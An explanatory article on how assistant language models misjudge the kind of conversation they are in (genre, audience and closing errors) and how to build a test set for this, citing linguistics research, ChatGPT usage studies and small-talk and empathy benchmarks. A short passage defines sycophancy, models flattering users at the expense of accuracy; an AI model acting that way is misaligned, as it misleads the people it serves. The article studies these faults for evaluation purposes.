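# How assistant language models misjudge the kind of conversation they are in, and how to test for it

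## The three errors and the terms needed to describe them

An assistant model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer people helpfully in a chat. People ask these models factual questions, request documents, complain about their day and make small talk, and a good reply in one of these exchanges is often a bad reply in another. A genre error is a reply that suits a different kind of exchange from the one the user is having. An audience error is a reply that addresses someone other than the person who will read it. A closing error is a reply that ends an exchange the user wants to continue, or prolongs one the user is ending.

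One prompt can illustrate all three errors. It comes from Vibesbench, a small independent project that publishes transcripts of conversations with language models. A user remarks that Jeff Goldblum's character had become a parody of himself in the later Jurassic films. The character is Ian Malcolm, the mathematician who spends much of *Jurassic Park* (1993) predicting that the park will fail. The user doesn't ask for anything. People make remarks like this on the way out of a cinema, and a companion would normally agree, quibble or offer another example.

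The replies that follow are constructed examples, and no model produced them. Here is a memo:

> **Ian Malcolm: Character Development Across the Franchise**
> *1993:* A sceptic whose warnings drive the plot.
> *2018–2022:* A returning figure with familiar mannerisms.
> *Contributing factors:* nostalgia, audience expectations, Goldblum's public persona.

Here is a paragraph for film executives:

> Legacy characters need a purpose beyond being recognized. Before bringing Malcolm back, I'd decide what he wants in this story, and I'd have the writers cut any line that's there only because audiences expect it from Goldblum.

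Here is a verdict that leaves nothing to add:

> Yes, the first film needed Malcolm's scepticism, but the later ones needed only his delivery, and he ended up as an impression of the original character.

And here is a reply that fits:

> Ha, yes, by *Dominion* he's mostly there to be Jeff Goldblum at people. I'd half defend the Senate hearing in *Fallen Kingdom*, though. At least he gets to be gloomy.

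The memo is a genre error, the advice to executives is an audience error, and the verdict is a closing error. By January 2026, Vibesbench had listed the same failures as "genre detection failure", "audience shift" and "ticket closing". At a support desk, a ticket is the record staff open for a customer's problem and close once they have dealt with it. Vibesbench also lists a fourth failure, a model's refusal to accept the user's account of recent events, but that is a dispute about facts and needs a different test.

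Vibesbench is limited as evidence because it is a single project and gives transcripts without error rates. A reader can agree that a reply has the fault, but cannot tell whether the fault occurs in one reply out of three or one out of three hundred. Vibesbench also objects to scoring by language models, which leaves the judgement to human readers. Many users compare models informally in a similar way, and they notice qualities such as tone and ease of use that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) tend to miss. But each person tries different prompts and judges by different tastes, so the findings are hard to combine. Vibesbench names the errors, but exact definitions have to come from older research on how people talk to one another.

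### How developers make an assistant model

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage the model will continue any kind of text, such as a film review or a quarrel. Further training turns the model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations with good replies, then asks people to compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and uses its scores to adjust the assistant. Developers also commonly train the assistant on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

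A chat model usually receives a system prompt before the user's first message. The system prompt contains instructions from the developer or from the operator (a company that builds a product on the model), and the user usually cannot see it. It might tell the model to act as a cooking helper or to keep its answers under a hundred words.

A friend who heard the Goldblum remark could also see the speaker's face, hear their voice, and perhaps draw on years of acquaintance. The model has only a sentence or two of text, some instructions written by someone else, and any notes the product keeps from earlier chats. Most of its evidence about the kind of conversation it is in therefore comes from the wording of the message.

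### Genre and register

Register, in linguistics, means the wording and grammar typical of a given situation. The situation usually explains these features. In face-to-face conversation, people share a place and time and can answer one another directly, so a speaker can say "he" or "that scene" and rely on the listener to ask if the reference is unclear. A newspaper writer has to spell out who did what and when, because the article has many readers in different places and none of them can interrupt.

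A chat with an assistant has some features of each. Both sides write and share no physical setting, but there is only one reader, who can respond at once. The constructed memo uses the register of the article. It gives dates and summarizes the character as if the reader had not seen the films, though the user plainly has.

Linguists often reserve the word genre for the conventions that shape a complete text, such as the greeting and signature of a letter. Conversational genre is a related but looser term for the kind of exchange under way (small talk, venting, a factual question, a request for a document) and the replies that suit it. Venting here means complaining for relief, when the speaker may not want a solution.

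A reply can get the register right and the conversational genre wrong, or the reverse, so counting headings and bullet points is at best a partial test for genre errors. If the memo lost its headings and gained some slang and a joke, it would sound like chat, but it could still be a survey of the character's development that nobody requested, which is a genre error. Conversely, a reply can do what small talk calls for, agreeing and bringing up a scene, in the stiff sentences of a company report.

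Neither category has clear boundaries. Most people recognise small talk or a news report without training in linguistics, yet the texts in each category vary a lot. A single message can also belong to two genres. "They wasted him in the later ones, which should I skip?" is both a remark and a question, and a reply to only one of them would not obviously be wrong.

### Who a reply is for

The word "hearer" covers people in quite different positions. The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the categories of speaker and hearer were too general, according to *Footing*, the International Society for Conversation Analysis' reference entry on his concept of that name. Some hearers are ratified, meaning that the others accept them as parties to the talk, while overhearers and eavesdroppers are not. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, also lists Goffman's distinction between addressed and unaddressed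 hearers. A guest at a dinner table is a ratified but unaddressed hearer while the host is talking to somebody else.

In *Language style as audience design* (1984), the sociolinguist Allan Bell ranked these positions by their distance from the speaker. The ranking depends on whether the speaker knows the person is there, accepts them as a participant, and addresses them directly.

| Role | Speaker knows of them | Ratified participant | Addressed |
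|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No |

Bell argues that an individual speaker changes style mainly in response to an audience. He expects the addressee to have the most influence, the auditor less and the overhearer less still. An eavesdropper can have none, because the speaker does not know the eavesdropper is there.

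His best illustration comes from his own research on New Zealand radio. Some newsreaders alternated between stations during the day, working from the same studios, and their style changed consistently with the station. The linguist William Labov had proposed that style depends on how much attention speakers give to their own speech, but it is hard to see why a newsreader would consistently give more attention for one station than for another.

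Bell also went back to an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl that supporters of the attention theory had relied on. In some conditions, noise in the earphones prevented a speaker from hearing himself, and in some he faced away from the interviewer. For the *th* in words like "thing", facing away lowered the share of standard pronunciations by 24 percentage points without the noise and by 9 points with it. The noise had no consistent effect, lowering the share by 10 points when he faced the interviewer and raising it by 5 when he did not. But for the *th* in words like "them", the noise mattered more than the interviewer, shifting the share by 13 points compared with 4. The newsreaders are better evidence, because Mahl's figures describe a single speaker and conflict between the two sounds.

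The theory builds on work by the psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues on accommodation, a speaker's shift towards the style of the person they are talking to. Bell cites a finding by Giles and Smith that speakers can shift too far, and that listeners may then find them patronising or ingratiating.

Much of this evidence concerns pronunciation, which is very different from the content of a typed reply. Bell argues that the same principle covers larger choices, including which language a bilingual person speaks and which pronouns a speaker selects. Applying it to assistant models extends it further, by analogy, but the set of roles carries over safely. In a chat, the user is the addressee. An operator who reads the logs afterwards is more like an auditor or an overhearer, depending on whether the user knows and accepts that someone may read them.

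The film executives in the constructed example have none of these roles, because they are absent. Bell calls absent people who influence a speaker's style referees. In referee design, a speaker moves away from the addressee's way of talking and towards that of an absent group, which Bell finds especially often in mass communication. This only partly resembles an audience error. A radio announcer who borrows a prestigious accent is still telling listeners the news, whereas someone who has only watched the film can't use advice about what to have the writers cut.

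A third party is sometimes the right reader. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord, the letter should address the landlord, and any comment around it should address the user. Identifying an audience error therefore requires knowing who will read each part of the reply.

### How people close a conversation

People have to coordinate to end a conversation. *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 paper by the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks, uses recordings and transcripts of natural talk to describe how they do it. The paper starts with how speakers take turns. One person speaks at a time, and whenever a speaker finishes, someone else may begin. These rules don't provide a way to end the conversation. If one person just goes quiet, the other attributes the silence to that person and may take it as a sign of anger or pique.

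An exchange of goodbyes solves part of the problem. It takes two utterances because the second shows the first speaker that the other has understood and is willing to stop now. Someone who says goodbye without leaving room for an answer comes across as brusque.

Ending a conversation with goodbyes alone would still cut people off. Speakers often hold back something they want to mention until it fits what the other person has just said, and that moment may never come. Schegloff and Sacks mention engineering students at Columbia University who arranged a meeting with their dean to air complaints but raised none. One of them explained afterwards that "the conversation never got around to that."

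Speakers guard against this by offering to end the conversation before they end it. Schegloff and Sacks call the offer a possible pre-closing. The simplest form is a "We-ell" or an "O.K." that falls in pitch and makes up the whole turn. The speaker passes up the chance to say more and gives it to the other person, who can bring up something new or also pass. If the answer is another "O.K.", the closing has begun. If the other person brings up something new, the conversation may go on for a long time. In one 85-page transcript of a two-person conversation, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20.

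A caller can also make the offer by saying "I'll let you go", and the person who answered can make it by pointing out that the call is costing the caller money. Both appeal to the other person's interests. "I gotta go" is more forceful, since it can interrupt a topic and does not invite a new one. The term includes the word "possible" because "O.K." has many other uses. "O.K." works as an offer to close when it comes at the recognisable end of a topic.

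Speakers have several ways of bringing a topic to that point, and one closely resembles the constructed verdict on Malcolm. A speaker offers a proverb or a piece of conventional wisdom as the lesson of the discussion, the other person agrees, and the topic ends. In one of the transcripts, a woman says that things always work out for the best, her friend replies "Oh certainly", and a few words later they are saying goodbye. The line about a character who ended as an impression has a similar effect, because the user can agree with it but has very little to respond to beyond that.

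That would be the right way to finish some conversations. Schegloff and Sacks describe exchanges that the participants expect from the start to have a single topic, where the end of the topic is the proper time to close. They suggest that once a request is satisfied or a complaint remedied, the exchange can end with a bare "O.K." from each side. Support calls are like this, and so are many questions to an assistant model. A user who asks what year *Jurassic Park* came out needs the year and perhaps nothing else. Vibesbench's phrase "ticket closing" is apt because the reply treats a remark as a request to be satisfied.

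Unlike someone on a telephone call, a user can leave a chat without a word and nobody will take offence, and can always type something else after a reply that sounds final. An assistant's closing error therefore seldom ends a conversation outright. More often it leaves the user without an obvious next thing to say. The opposite error is to keep a conversation going after the user has signalled that it can end. For example, "Ok, thanks" after an answer may well be an offer to close, and an assistant that replies with several new suggestions declines that offer.

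### Factual error, flattery and refusal

A reply can be true, polite and permitted and still be unsuited to the kind of conversation it is in. A reply that agreed with the user and added that Goldblum was at his worst in *Jurassic Park III* would suit the conversation well, but it would be false because he does not appear in that film. The memo's account of the character is defensible, but the memo is not a suitable answer to a passing remark, and better facts would not make it one.

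Flattery, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy, means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or useful. A reply that called the Goldblum remark a brilliant insight would be flattery whether it continued as chat or as a memo. Agreement alone is weaker evidence of flattery, because small talk depends on a lot of it. A test that counted every "ha, yes" as flattery would penalise the one constructed reply that fits the conversation.

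When a model refuses, it withholds something. For example, it might decline to discuss a living actor, and whether it should is a question about the developer's rules. The model isn't withholding anything when it produces the memo, the advice or the verdict, and the memo gives the user considerably more than the remark called for.

Genre, audience and closing errors can also occur separately. The verdict on Malcolm is conversational and addressed to the user, so its only fault is its finality. Advice meant for executives could be written as a friendly one-liner, which would get the audience wrong but not the genre. A long report is likely to combine all three errors, since it has no particular reader and usually ends on a conclusion. Anyone scoring such a reply needs a separate mark for each error, because a single mark for overall fit would not show which error a correction had removed.

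## Deciding what a message calls for and building a test set

Evaluators must decide what a message called for before they can call a reply wrong. They should decide this before seeing any replies, because a fluent two-page answer makes it easy to believe that the user wanted two pages.

A scorer can spot all three errors by answering four questions about each message. The first is what the user is doing. This is the conversational genre, and the scorer needs to know it to spot a genre error. The second is who will read or hear the reply. Usually only the user will, but a wedding speech is also for the guests, and a scorer who doesn't know that can't spot an audience error. The third is what form the reply should take, including its length, layout and register. The genre doesn't settle this, because one person who asks how to train for a marathon wants a paragraph and another wants a table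 to put on the fridge. The fourth is whether the exchange is open or finished, which the scorer needs to know to recognise a closing error.

The table applies the scheme to five constructed messages.

| Message | What is the user doing? | Who will read the reply? | What form suits it? | Open or finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "finally finished the jigsaw. one piece missing, obviously" | Making small talk | The user | A sentence or two of chat | Open |
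| "Write a one-page handout on Ian Malcolm for my film class." | Requesting a document | The class, with any covering remark for the user | A page with headings | Finished once the handout is done, unless the user wants changes |
| "third email to my landlord about the boiler and still nothing" | Venting, or leading up to a request for help | The user | A few sentences | Open |
| "can you write something about my dad for saturday" | Requesting a document, but which one? | Probably guests | Unclear: a toast, a eulogy, a verse for a card | Open until the user names the occasion |
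| "ok thanks, that worked" (after advice on restarting a boiler) | Closing | The user | A few words | Finished |

The jigsaw, handout and thanks messages are easy to label. The landlord message is harder because its wording fits both someone who wants to vent and someone about to ask for help. The labeller should write down both readings and the replies that would be acceptable under each. A line of sympathy with an offer to draft a fourth email passes under either reading, while a finished email passes only if the user was about to ask for one.

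In the message about the father, the user clearly wants the model to write something, but the event on Saturday could be a birthday or a funeral. A model that guesses could write a cheerful toast for someone in mourning, so the model should ask what the occasion is.

Ambiguous messages belong in the test set, but a tester should report the results on them separately. The tester can count errors on clear messages, but on ambiguous ones it matters more whether the reply allows for the other reading.

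Labels also depend on earlier turns. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the message "10 more", which makes no sense alone but plainly asks for a longer list when it follows a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. The study's automatic labelling therefore included up to ten earlier messages. The human raters who checked the labels saw only the user's last message and a model's one-sentence summary of what the user intended, such as "User is complaining about grandmother". Raters who read that summary learn that the message is a complaint before they have judged it. Labellers for a genre test should read the earlier turns themselves.

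In logs of real conversations, the user's next message can also show what the previous one called for. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) describes the "next-turn proof procedure", in which a researcher checks an interpretation of one turn against the other speaker's response to it. With a chatbot, that response comes from the model under test, so it proves nothing about what the user meant, and the researcher has to look at the user's following message instead. Someone who answers sympathy with "yes but what do I DO" wanted advice. But the user may leave without replying, and even a reply can be weak evidence. When Chatterji and colleagues' raters tried to judge satisfaction from the user's next message, they agreed only a little more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.20).

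### What people send to chatbots

A test set should bear some relation to what people really write. The main source on this is still a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Chatterji and colleagues on OpenAI's economic research team, with the Harvard economist David Deming. They drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, dating from May 2024 to June 2025, and used a language model to sort the messages by intent. In 49% of the messages the user was Asking (seeking information or advice), in 40% Doing (having the model produce something), and in 11% Expressing, which the labelling instructions define as neither of the other two.

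The share of messages classed as Expressing grew from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. ChatGPT users were then sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, so roughly 360 million of those were Expressing. Even a low error rate on these messages would affect a lot of people.

This definition is a problem for a genre test because it is based only on what a message lacks. OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes the category as "usually involving personal reflection, exploration, and play". But the definition also puts "ok thanks, that worked", the jigsaw remark and the complaint about the landlord under Expressing, though each needs a different reply. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reuses the definition and has the same problem. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), which reports an experiment that gave participants an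 AI chat tool, lists a more useful category: open-ended, sometimes playful talk with no clear goal beyond conversation. It separately lists help with writing witty replies to other people, which someone other than the user will read.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages into 24 topics, but messages under the same topic can need different replies. Relationships and Personal Reflection accounts for 1.9% of messages. The examples that define it for the labelling model include "Im feeling worried." and a question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary. The first person may want comfort, while the second wants ideas. Topic is also a poor guide to how a reply should be formatted. In the paper's example, one user asks for advice on recovering from a sports injury and another asks for a customised recovery plan to print or save. Both requests fall under Practical Guidance, but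 a page of headed sections would suit only the second. When a conversation involves several kinds of request, the labelling model has to choose the one most relevant to the last message, so the label for a message that is half complaint and half question covers only one half.

The sample leaves out users under 18, logged-out users, and conversations that users had deleted. If people delete personal conversations more readily than practical ones, the reported share of Expressing is too low.

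Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) give newer figures in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and each person donated a complete ChatGPT history. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. By the end, the classifier marked roughly a fifth of conversations in each country as Expressing. Among 449 people with long enough histories, the Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, so the growth did not come only from new users with different habits.

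That fifth is almost certainly too high. One author labelled 194 conversations by hand to check the classifier. It found 78% of the conversations the author labelled Expressing, but only 35% of those it called Expressing had that label. If the same rates held throughout, a reported fifth would mean a true share of about 9%. The growth might remain after such a correction, but the share can't be compared directly with Chatterji and colleagues' 11%, because the two papers define Expressing differently and one counts conversations while the other counts single messages.

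The more useful result for a test designer came from one author's reading of 100 Expressing conversations from each country. Few contained only emotional expression, and nearly all included a request for information, advice or a task. A Nigerian user, for example, described paying a large sum to an online seller who had gone silent, and asked what to do. The answer depends on the personal details, so one reply has to address both the complaint and the request. No second reader checked these findings, and the classifier's errors would have caused some ordinary requests to be included. Still, the results suggest that a test set containing only pure venting would miss a very common case. The labelling scheme should allow two answers to "what is the user doing?", and some test messages should need both.

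A conversation that contains requests may also contain many messages that don't ask for anything. The jigsaw remark could come in the middle of a series of spreadsheet questions, and a model that answered it with a list of replacement-piece suppliers would still have misjudged what the remark called for.

### Why informality is a weak cue

Lower case, missing punctuation and slang are unreliable signs of casual talk, because many people don't write in full sentences when they give a chatbot a task.

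*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that people wrote to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. The messages came from the part of service chats where users explain what they need, so people in both groups wanted something done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality | Score with human agents, relative to chatbots | Statistically significant? |
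|---|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% | Yes |
| Grammar | +5.3% | Yes |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% | Yes |
| Informativeness | −0.5% | No |
| Clarity of the request | −0.5% | No |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% | No |

People were blunter with the chatbots than with humans but gave them about as much information. Zhang and Yu give only relative differences because the data are private, and they don't state how many messages they compared. They also don't report assigning people at random to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, but none of the six scores measures length. Because everyone had a task, the study can't show how people's small talk differs from their requests.

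It does undermine the assumption that a casual message is probably a chatty one. The low share of Expressing messages undermines it further. Suppose 80% of Expressing messages and half of all other messages are informal (both figures are invented). With Expressing at 11%, 1,000 messages would include 88 informal Expressing messages and 445 informal Asking or Doing messages. A model that treated every informal message as chat would be wrong about five times out of six.

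Politeness is also unreliable, because its rules vary even between speakers of one language, and a missing "please" may show only where the user grew up. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that "please" is routine in British English, but that Americans often avoid it, especially where one person has power over the other.

The content of a message is a better guide. Zhang and Yu's paper includes a constructed example of the terse style, "paris next month. flights hotels?", which is as informal as the jigsaw remark but is almost certainly a request, because it names a place, a date and two things to book. A message that contains no request may still lead to one. Okada found that users sometimes send pre-requests, which check whether the other party can help before asking for help. "Do you know much about boilers?" is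 probably a pre-request, so it would be odd to reply only "Yes, quite a lot!"

### When people disagree about the right reply

Careful labellers who have read the whole conversation will still sometimes disagree. Some disagreements are mistakes, but others reflect differences in what people expect from a conversation, and a majority vote would make the larger group's expectations the correct answer.

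*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this problem. It treats style as dependent on the situation, the relationship between the speakers and their culture, and raters from different cultural backgrounds labelled the data. The paper reports that leading models of the time adapted poorly. One of its three requirements for such tests is "subjective correctness", meaning that the right answer can depend on who is judging. Cultural style is only part of what a genre label covers, but the requirement applies to genre labels too. A test set should keep each rater's label and some information about the rater, so that the tester can see if, for example, British raters accept a joke in reply to the landlord complaint but raters from elsewhere find it dismissive.

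Matching the user's style isn't a safe default. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites a study in which speakers of that dialect rated chatbots lower when the chatbots used more of its features. A labeller from outside the community might well have marked the replies with more of those features as better.

In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 88.6% of Doing conversations were in English, compared with 68.7% of Expressing ones. Most of the gap came from differences in topic, but an English-only test set still covers requests for documents better than it covers personal talk.

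The model can also ask the user. It should do so when (1 − *p*) × *W* is greater than *A*, where *p* is the chance that its best guess is right, *W* is the harm a wrong guess would do, and *A* is the burden of the question on the user. For the message about the father, suppose the model has a 60% chance of guessing the occasion correctly and a wrong guess is ten times as bad as a short question. If asking counts as 1, the expected harm of guessing is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the model should ask. For the jigsaw remark, the guess that it is small talk might have a 95% chance of being right, and a mistake might count as only 2. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the model should just chat.

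These numbers are illustrative, and the harm done by asking depends on the conversation. In small talk, asking can itself be a genre error. "Would you like sympathy or practical suggestions?" is reasonable from a counsellor but strange from a friend who has just heard about a jigsaw.

The formula also leaves out a third option, a short reply that works on more than one reading of the message. For example, the model could reply, "Three emails, that's ridiculous. Want me to write a fourth that he can't ignore?" This expresses sympathy first, and the user can decline the help by continuing to complain. Asking makes most sense when no such reply exists, when the user clearly wants something made, and when the possible results are very different. A test set should therefore include messages where the model should ask and others where it shouldn't, so that a model can't do well by asking every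 time.

### Writing the test messages

The most informative test items are minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the cue being tested. For a genre error, that cue is usually whether the message contains a request. Style can also mislead a model, so it helps to write each message in two styles, with and without the request, for four versions in total.

| | No request | Request for a document |
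|---|---|---|
| Casual | "third email to my landlord about the boiler n still nothing" | "third email to my landlord about the boiler n still nothing. write me a 4th" |
| Formal | "I have now emailed my landlord three times about the boiler and have received no reply." | "I have now emailed my landlord three times about the boiler and have received no reply. Please write a fourth email." |

A model that judges the situation correctly will write an email for the messages in the right-hand column and not for those in the left, whatever their style. If a model follows style instead, it will reply chattily to the messages in the top row and produce documents for those in the bottom row. A test without the formal complaint and the casual request could not distinguish the two models.

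The right-hand column keeps a model from passing by giving every message the same kind of reply. A model that answers everything in two friendly sentences would get full marks on a test made up only of small talk, but it would be useless to anyone who needed a letter. If the tester counts a pair as passed only when both replies are right, that model scores zero. The same rule applies to the other errors, so a test for audience errors needs some messages where a third party really is the reader, and a test for closing errors needs some exchanges that ought to end.

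A language model asked to produce the variants can change more than it should. Zhang and Yu trained a model on 13,000 messages to human agents to recognise what users wanted, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. When they had Claude rewrite the chatbot messages before the test in the style people use with human agents, with instructions to preserve the meaning, accuracy fell by a relative 1.9%. Zhang and Yu suspect that rewriting removed small clues to the user's intent or introduced unnatural phrasing. Their sample rewrite changes what a traveller is asking for, from "good" flights and hotels to the "best deals".

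A test built on synthetic variants can make a model look more robust than it is. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting dialect features by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning problems much less than having people rewrite the same problems. People should write the pairs, or at least read every one, and someone who writes in the style being tested should check them.

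A test set needs later turns as well as first messages, which are the easiest to collect. By the fifth turn, the model's context includes its own earlier replies, and a run of structured answers may encourage another. A good later-turn item changes the kind of conversation partway through. For example, after the model has written the fourth email, the user might add "he'll ignore this one too, watch", which calls for a wry sentence rather than a revised draft. The tester can also keep the last message fixed and change what came before. An "ok" after a solved problem suggests that the exchange is over, but if the model has just asked "shall I start with the kitchen?", it should continue.

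Either the tester or the model being tested can write the assistant's earlier turns in these items. If the tester writes them, every model gets the same conversation, but the test misses how a model's own earlier replies affect its later ones. If each model writes its own, the test is more realistic, but the results are harder to compare. Running a smaller set with model-written turns would show whether the difference matters.

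Finally, the prompt should not name the genre. An instruction such as "the user is making small talk, reply accordingly" supplies the judgement the test is supposed to measure. Asking the model to classify the message first has a similar effect. A model may also classify well and still reply badly. In their study of African American English, De Timmerman and colleagues found such a gap between recognising a way of speaking and responding to it.

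They took 100 extracts from recorded interviews with speakers of the dialect and gave them to two small models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. In one task, the models had to say whether an extract contained particular grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "she fun". Gemini with step-by-step reasoning switched on did best, scoring up to 0.91 on a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. In the other task, the models wrote the next turn of the conversation. The same Gemini setup used at least one of the features in only 5.0% of its turns, the lowest rate of any setup, compared with 14% of the real speakers' next turns. The comparison rests on just 100 human turns, but the recognition task alone would have given a tester a very different impression of the model.

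The researchers deliberately left any mention of dialect, variety or register out of the second task's prompt, so any dialect features in the output were a response to the conversation itself. They also presented the task as continuing a transcript of speech, because they expected a chatbot framing to bring out the register that developers train into their models. This was a sensible precaution, but they didn't compare the two framings, so its effect is untested.

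A test of assistant models should present the messages as ordinary chat rather than as a transcript, because the trained-in chatbot register is part of what the test has to detect. De Timmerman and colleagues also gave the models a one-line summary of what the next speaker would say. That was reasonable in a study of wording, but in a genre test a summary such as "the speaker sympathises about the boiler" would reveal the answer. The system prompt can reveal it too. "You are a friendly companion" favours chat and "You are a professional writing assistant" favours documents, so a tester should use the same neutral system prompt for both halves of every pair and publish it with the results.

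## Casual or emotional talk answered as a task

Genre errors are easiest to see in casual talk, because someone who mentions the weather usually wants neither help nor information. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) gives the example of Alex, a fictional care-home resident who tells a robot that the weekend will be nice and asks how it would spend the time. The robot replies with a forecast, including daytime highs in Fahrenheit and Celsius. The researchers wanted to build a robot that could make small talk well, so they first measured how language models of the time handled it.

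### Small talk with three older models

Three volunteers held 150 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. Every model had the system prompt "You are a friendly companion who engages in casual, small talk conversation." The volunteers typed at a command line over 15 days, without knowing which model they were talking to, and kept each conversation going for at least ten turns. Two research assistants then rated 1,547 responses from the volunteers and the models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

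The raters scored wordiness, specificity, tone and coherence (how well a response kept to related topics) from 1 to 5. They also scored how much each response gave information, offered help, expressed a feeling or opinion, or encouraged the other person to say more. Ramnauth and colleagues converted these four scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Quality | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wordiness (1–5) | 4.55 | 1.23 |
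| Specificity (1–5) | 4.54 | 1.66 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 1.88 | 4.56 |
| Positive tone (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| Gives information (0–1) | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Offers help (0–1) | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Expresses a feeling or opinion (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Draws the other person out (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.40 |

People briefly gave opinions and asked questions, and almost never informed or helped the model. The models wrote far more, and much of it was facts and assistance. All eight differences are statistically significant, but the one in tone is too small to matter. ChatGPT-3.5 came closest to the people, although it was also the least consistent of the three models.

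The study shows that these models wrote like assistants even when the system prompt told them to make small talk. They might well have done worse without that instruction, but the study doesn't test whether a model can recognise small talk for itself.

The scores for people come from three volunteers typing to a chatbot. Zhang and Yu described messages to chatbots as shorter than messages to human agents, so two friends texting each other might score higher than 1.23 for wordiness. The raters could probably also guess who had written the longest responses. But the gap is more than three points on a scale that spans four, and these problems are unlikely to account for most of it.

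As the conversations went on, wordiness also rose by 0.10 points per response and specificity by 0.11, while coherence fell by 0.10. Over ten responses, that is almost a full point on each scale. The models also gave more information, offered slightly more help and did less to draw the other person out. The reported rise for information, 0.18 per response, can't be right on a scale from 0 to 1 because ten responses would take it well past the top, so only the direction of that result is usable.

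Ramnauth and colleagues describe the drift as forgetfulness, meaning that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. The models' long replies may also have led to more long replies. Some of the conversations turned to career planning or personal philosophy, and if those subjects tended to come up late, longer replies would have suited them. Whatever the cause, a test of opening messages alone would probably have underestimated the error in these models.

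The volunteers' comments point to two problems with the replies. Some replies made it hard to continue the conversation. One model offered to answer any more questions and wished the volunteer a fantastic weekend, and the volunteer couldn't see how to go on without forcing it. (A later section covers closing errors like this.) Other replies asked too many questions. A volunteer who mentioned learning the piano got at least four in a single reply, about the decision to start, the inspiration for it, the difficulties and a favourite song. A developer who fixed the first problem by telling the model to ask more questions could easily make the second worse.

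Another volunteer gave an opinion about phones, and the bot explained how friends with iPhones can make switching easier. The reply broadly agreed, yet the volunteer felt "reprimanded for conveying an opinion". Unrequested information can sound like correction. Finally, when a volunteer brought up pressure at work, the bot asked what else was adding to the stress, and the volunteer felt that it was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole". Ramnauth and colleagues call these exchanges emotional loops.

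### What newer tests cover

The three models are long out of date, and there appears to be no comparable small-talk test of models from 2025 or 2026, so no published measurement shows how often a current model answers a passing remark with a briefing. A few recent benchmarks test something similar.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional scriptwriters to write natural, casual dialogues and had models, including GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5, supply the next turn. Five people compared each candidate with the scriptwriter's own line. In one sample, where a customer is choosing a car, the scriptwriter's assistant names a popular truck and asks whether the customer has driven one, while the other candidate is a numbered list of six questions. One annotator judged the list different in style and not a reasonable continuation.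 In another sample, about a printer, a long set of instructions received the lowest mark for style but was still rated reasonable. The customers in these dialogues want something done, though, so a list at least correctly treats their messages as requests for help.

*NC-Bench* (2026) tests conversational skill more broadly, but one of its sample prompts describes the exchange to the model as "an ordinary conversation" and specifies turns of about one sentence. The user then asks how an index fund differs from a mutual fund. A model can do well on that item without working out what kind of conversation it is in.

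*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on emotional loops. The researchers used a language model to play users who confide more or less during a conversation. These simulated users also made small talk, but only as unscored filler. The researchers compared replies to equally personal messages that followed different conversation histories. What users had confided earlier affected the replies, particularly whether a model accepted or challenged the user's view. Most of these effects were still detectable, though weaker, after four turns of shallow talk.

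Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in an existing collection of support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when people stepped back from a personal subject, rather than when they opened up. Someone who has talked about a bad week and then mentions lunch may want to change the subject, and a model that keeps counselling them has missed that. The users were simulated and other models judged the replies, so the result supports including such moments in a test but doesn't establish how often models make this mistake.

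### When sympathy replaces help, and help replaces sympathy

In emotional talk, a model can offer reassurance in place of the help a user asked for, or unrequested problem-solving in place of emotional support. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, built a benchmark that measures both errors. They call the first goal displacement and the second reverse displacement.

They wrote 230 scenarios in areas such as health, money, work and family, varying whether the user is distressed and whether a hard fact stands in the way of the obvious answer.

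| Group | Scenarios | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle only | 65 | Someone with $12,000 of card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrency to buy | Encouragement in place of a frank answer |
| Distress and an obstacle | 65 | A frightened, uninsured person with newly diagnosed diabetes doesn't know how to afford insulin | Comfort in place of practical help |
| Support only | 35 | Someone is furious that a coworker took credit for their idea, and wants no advice | Advice in place of comfort |
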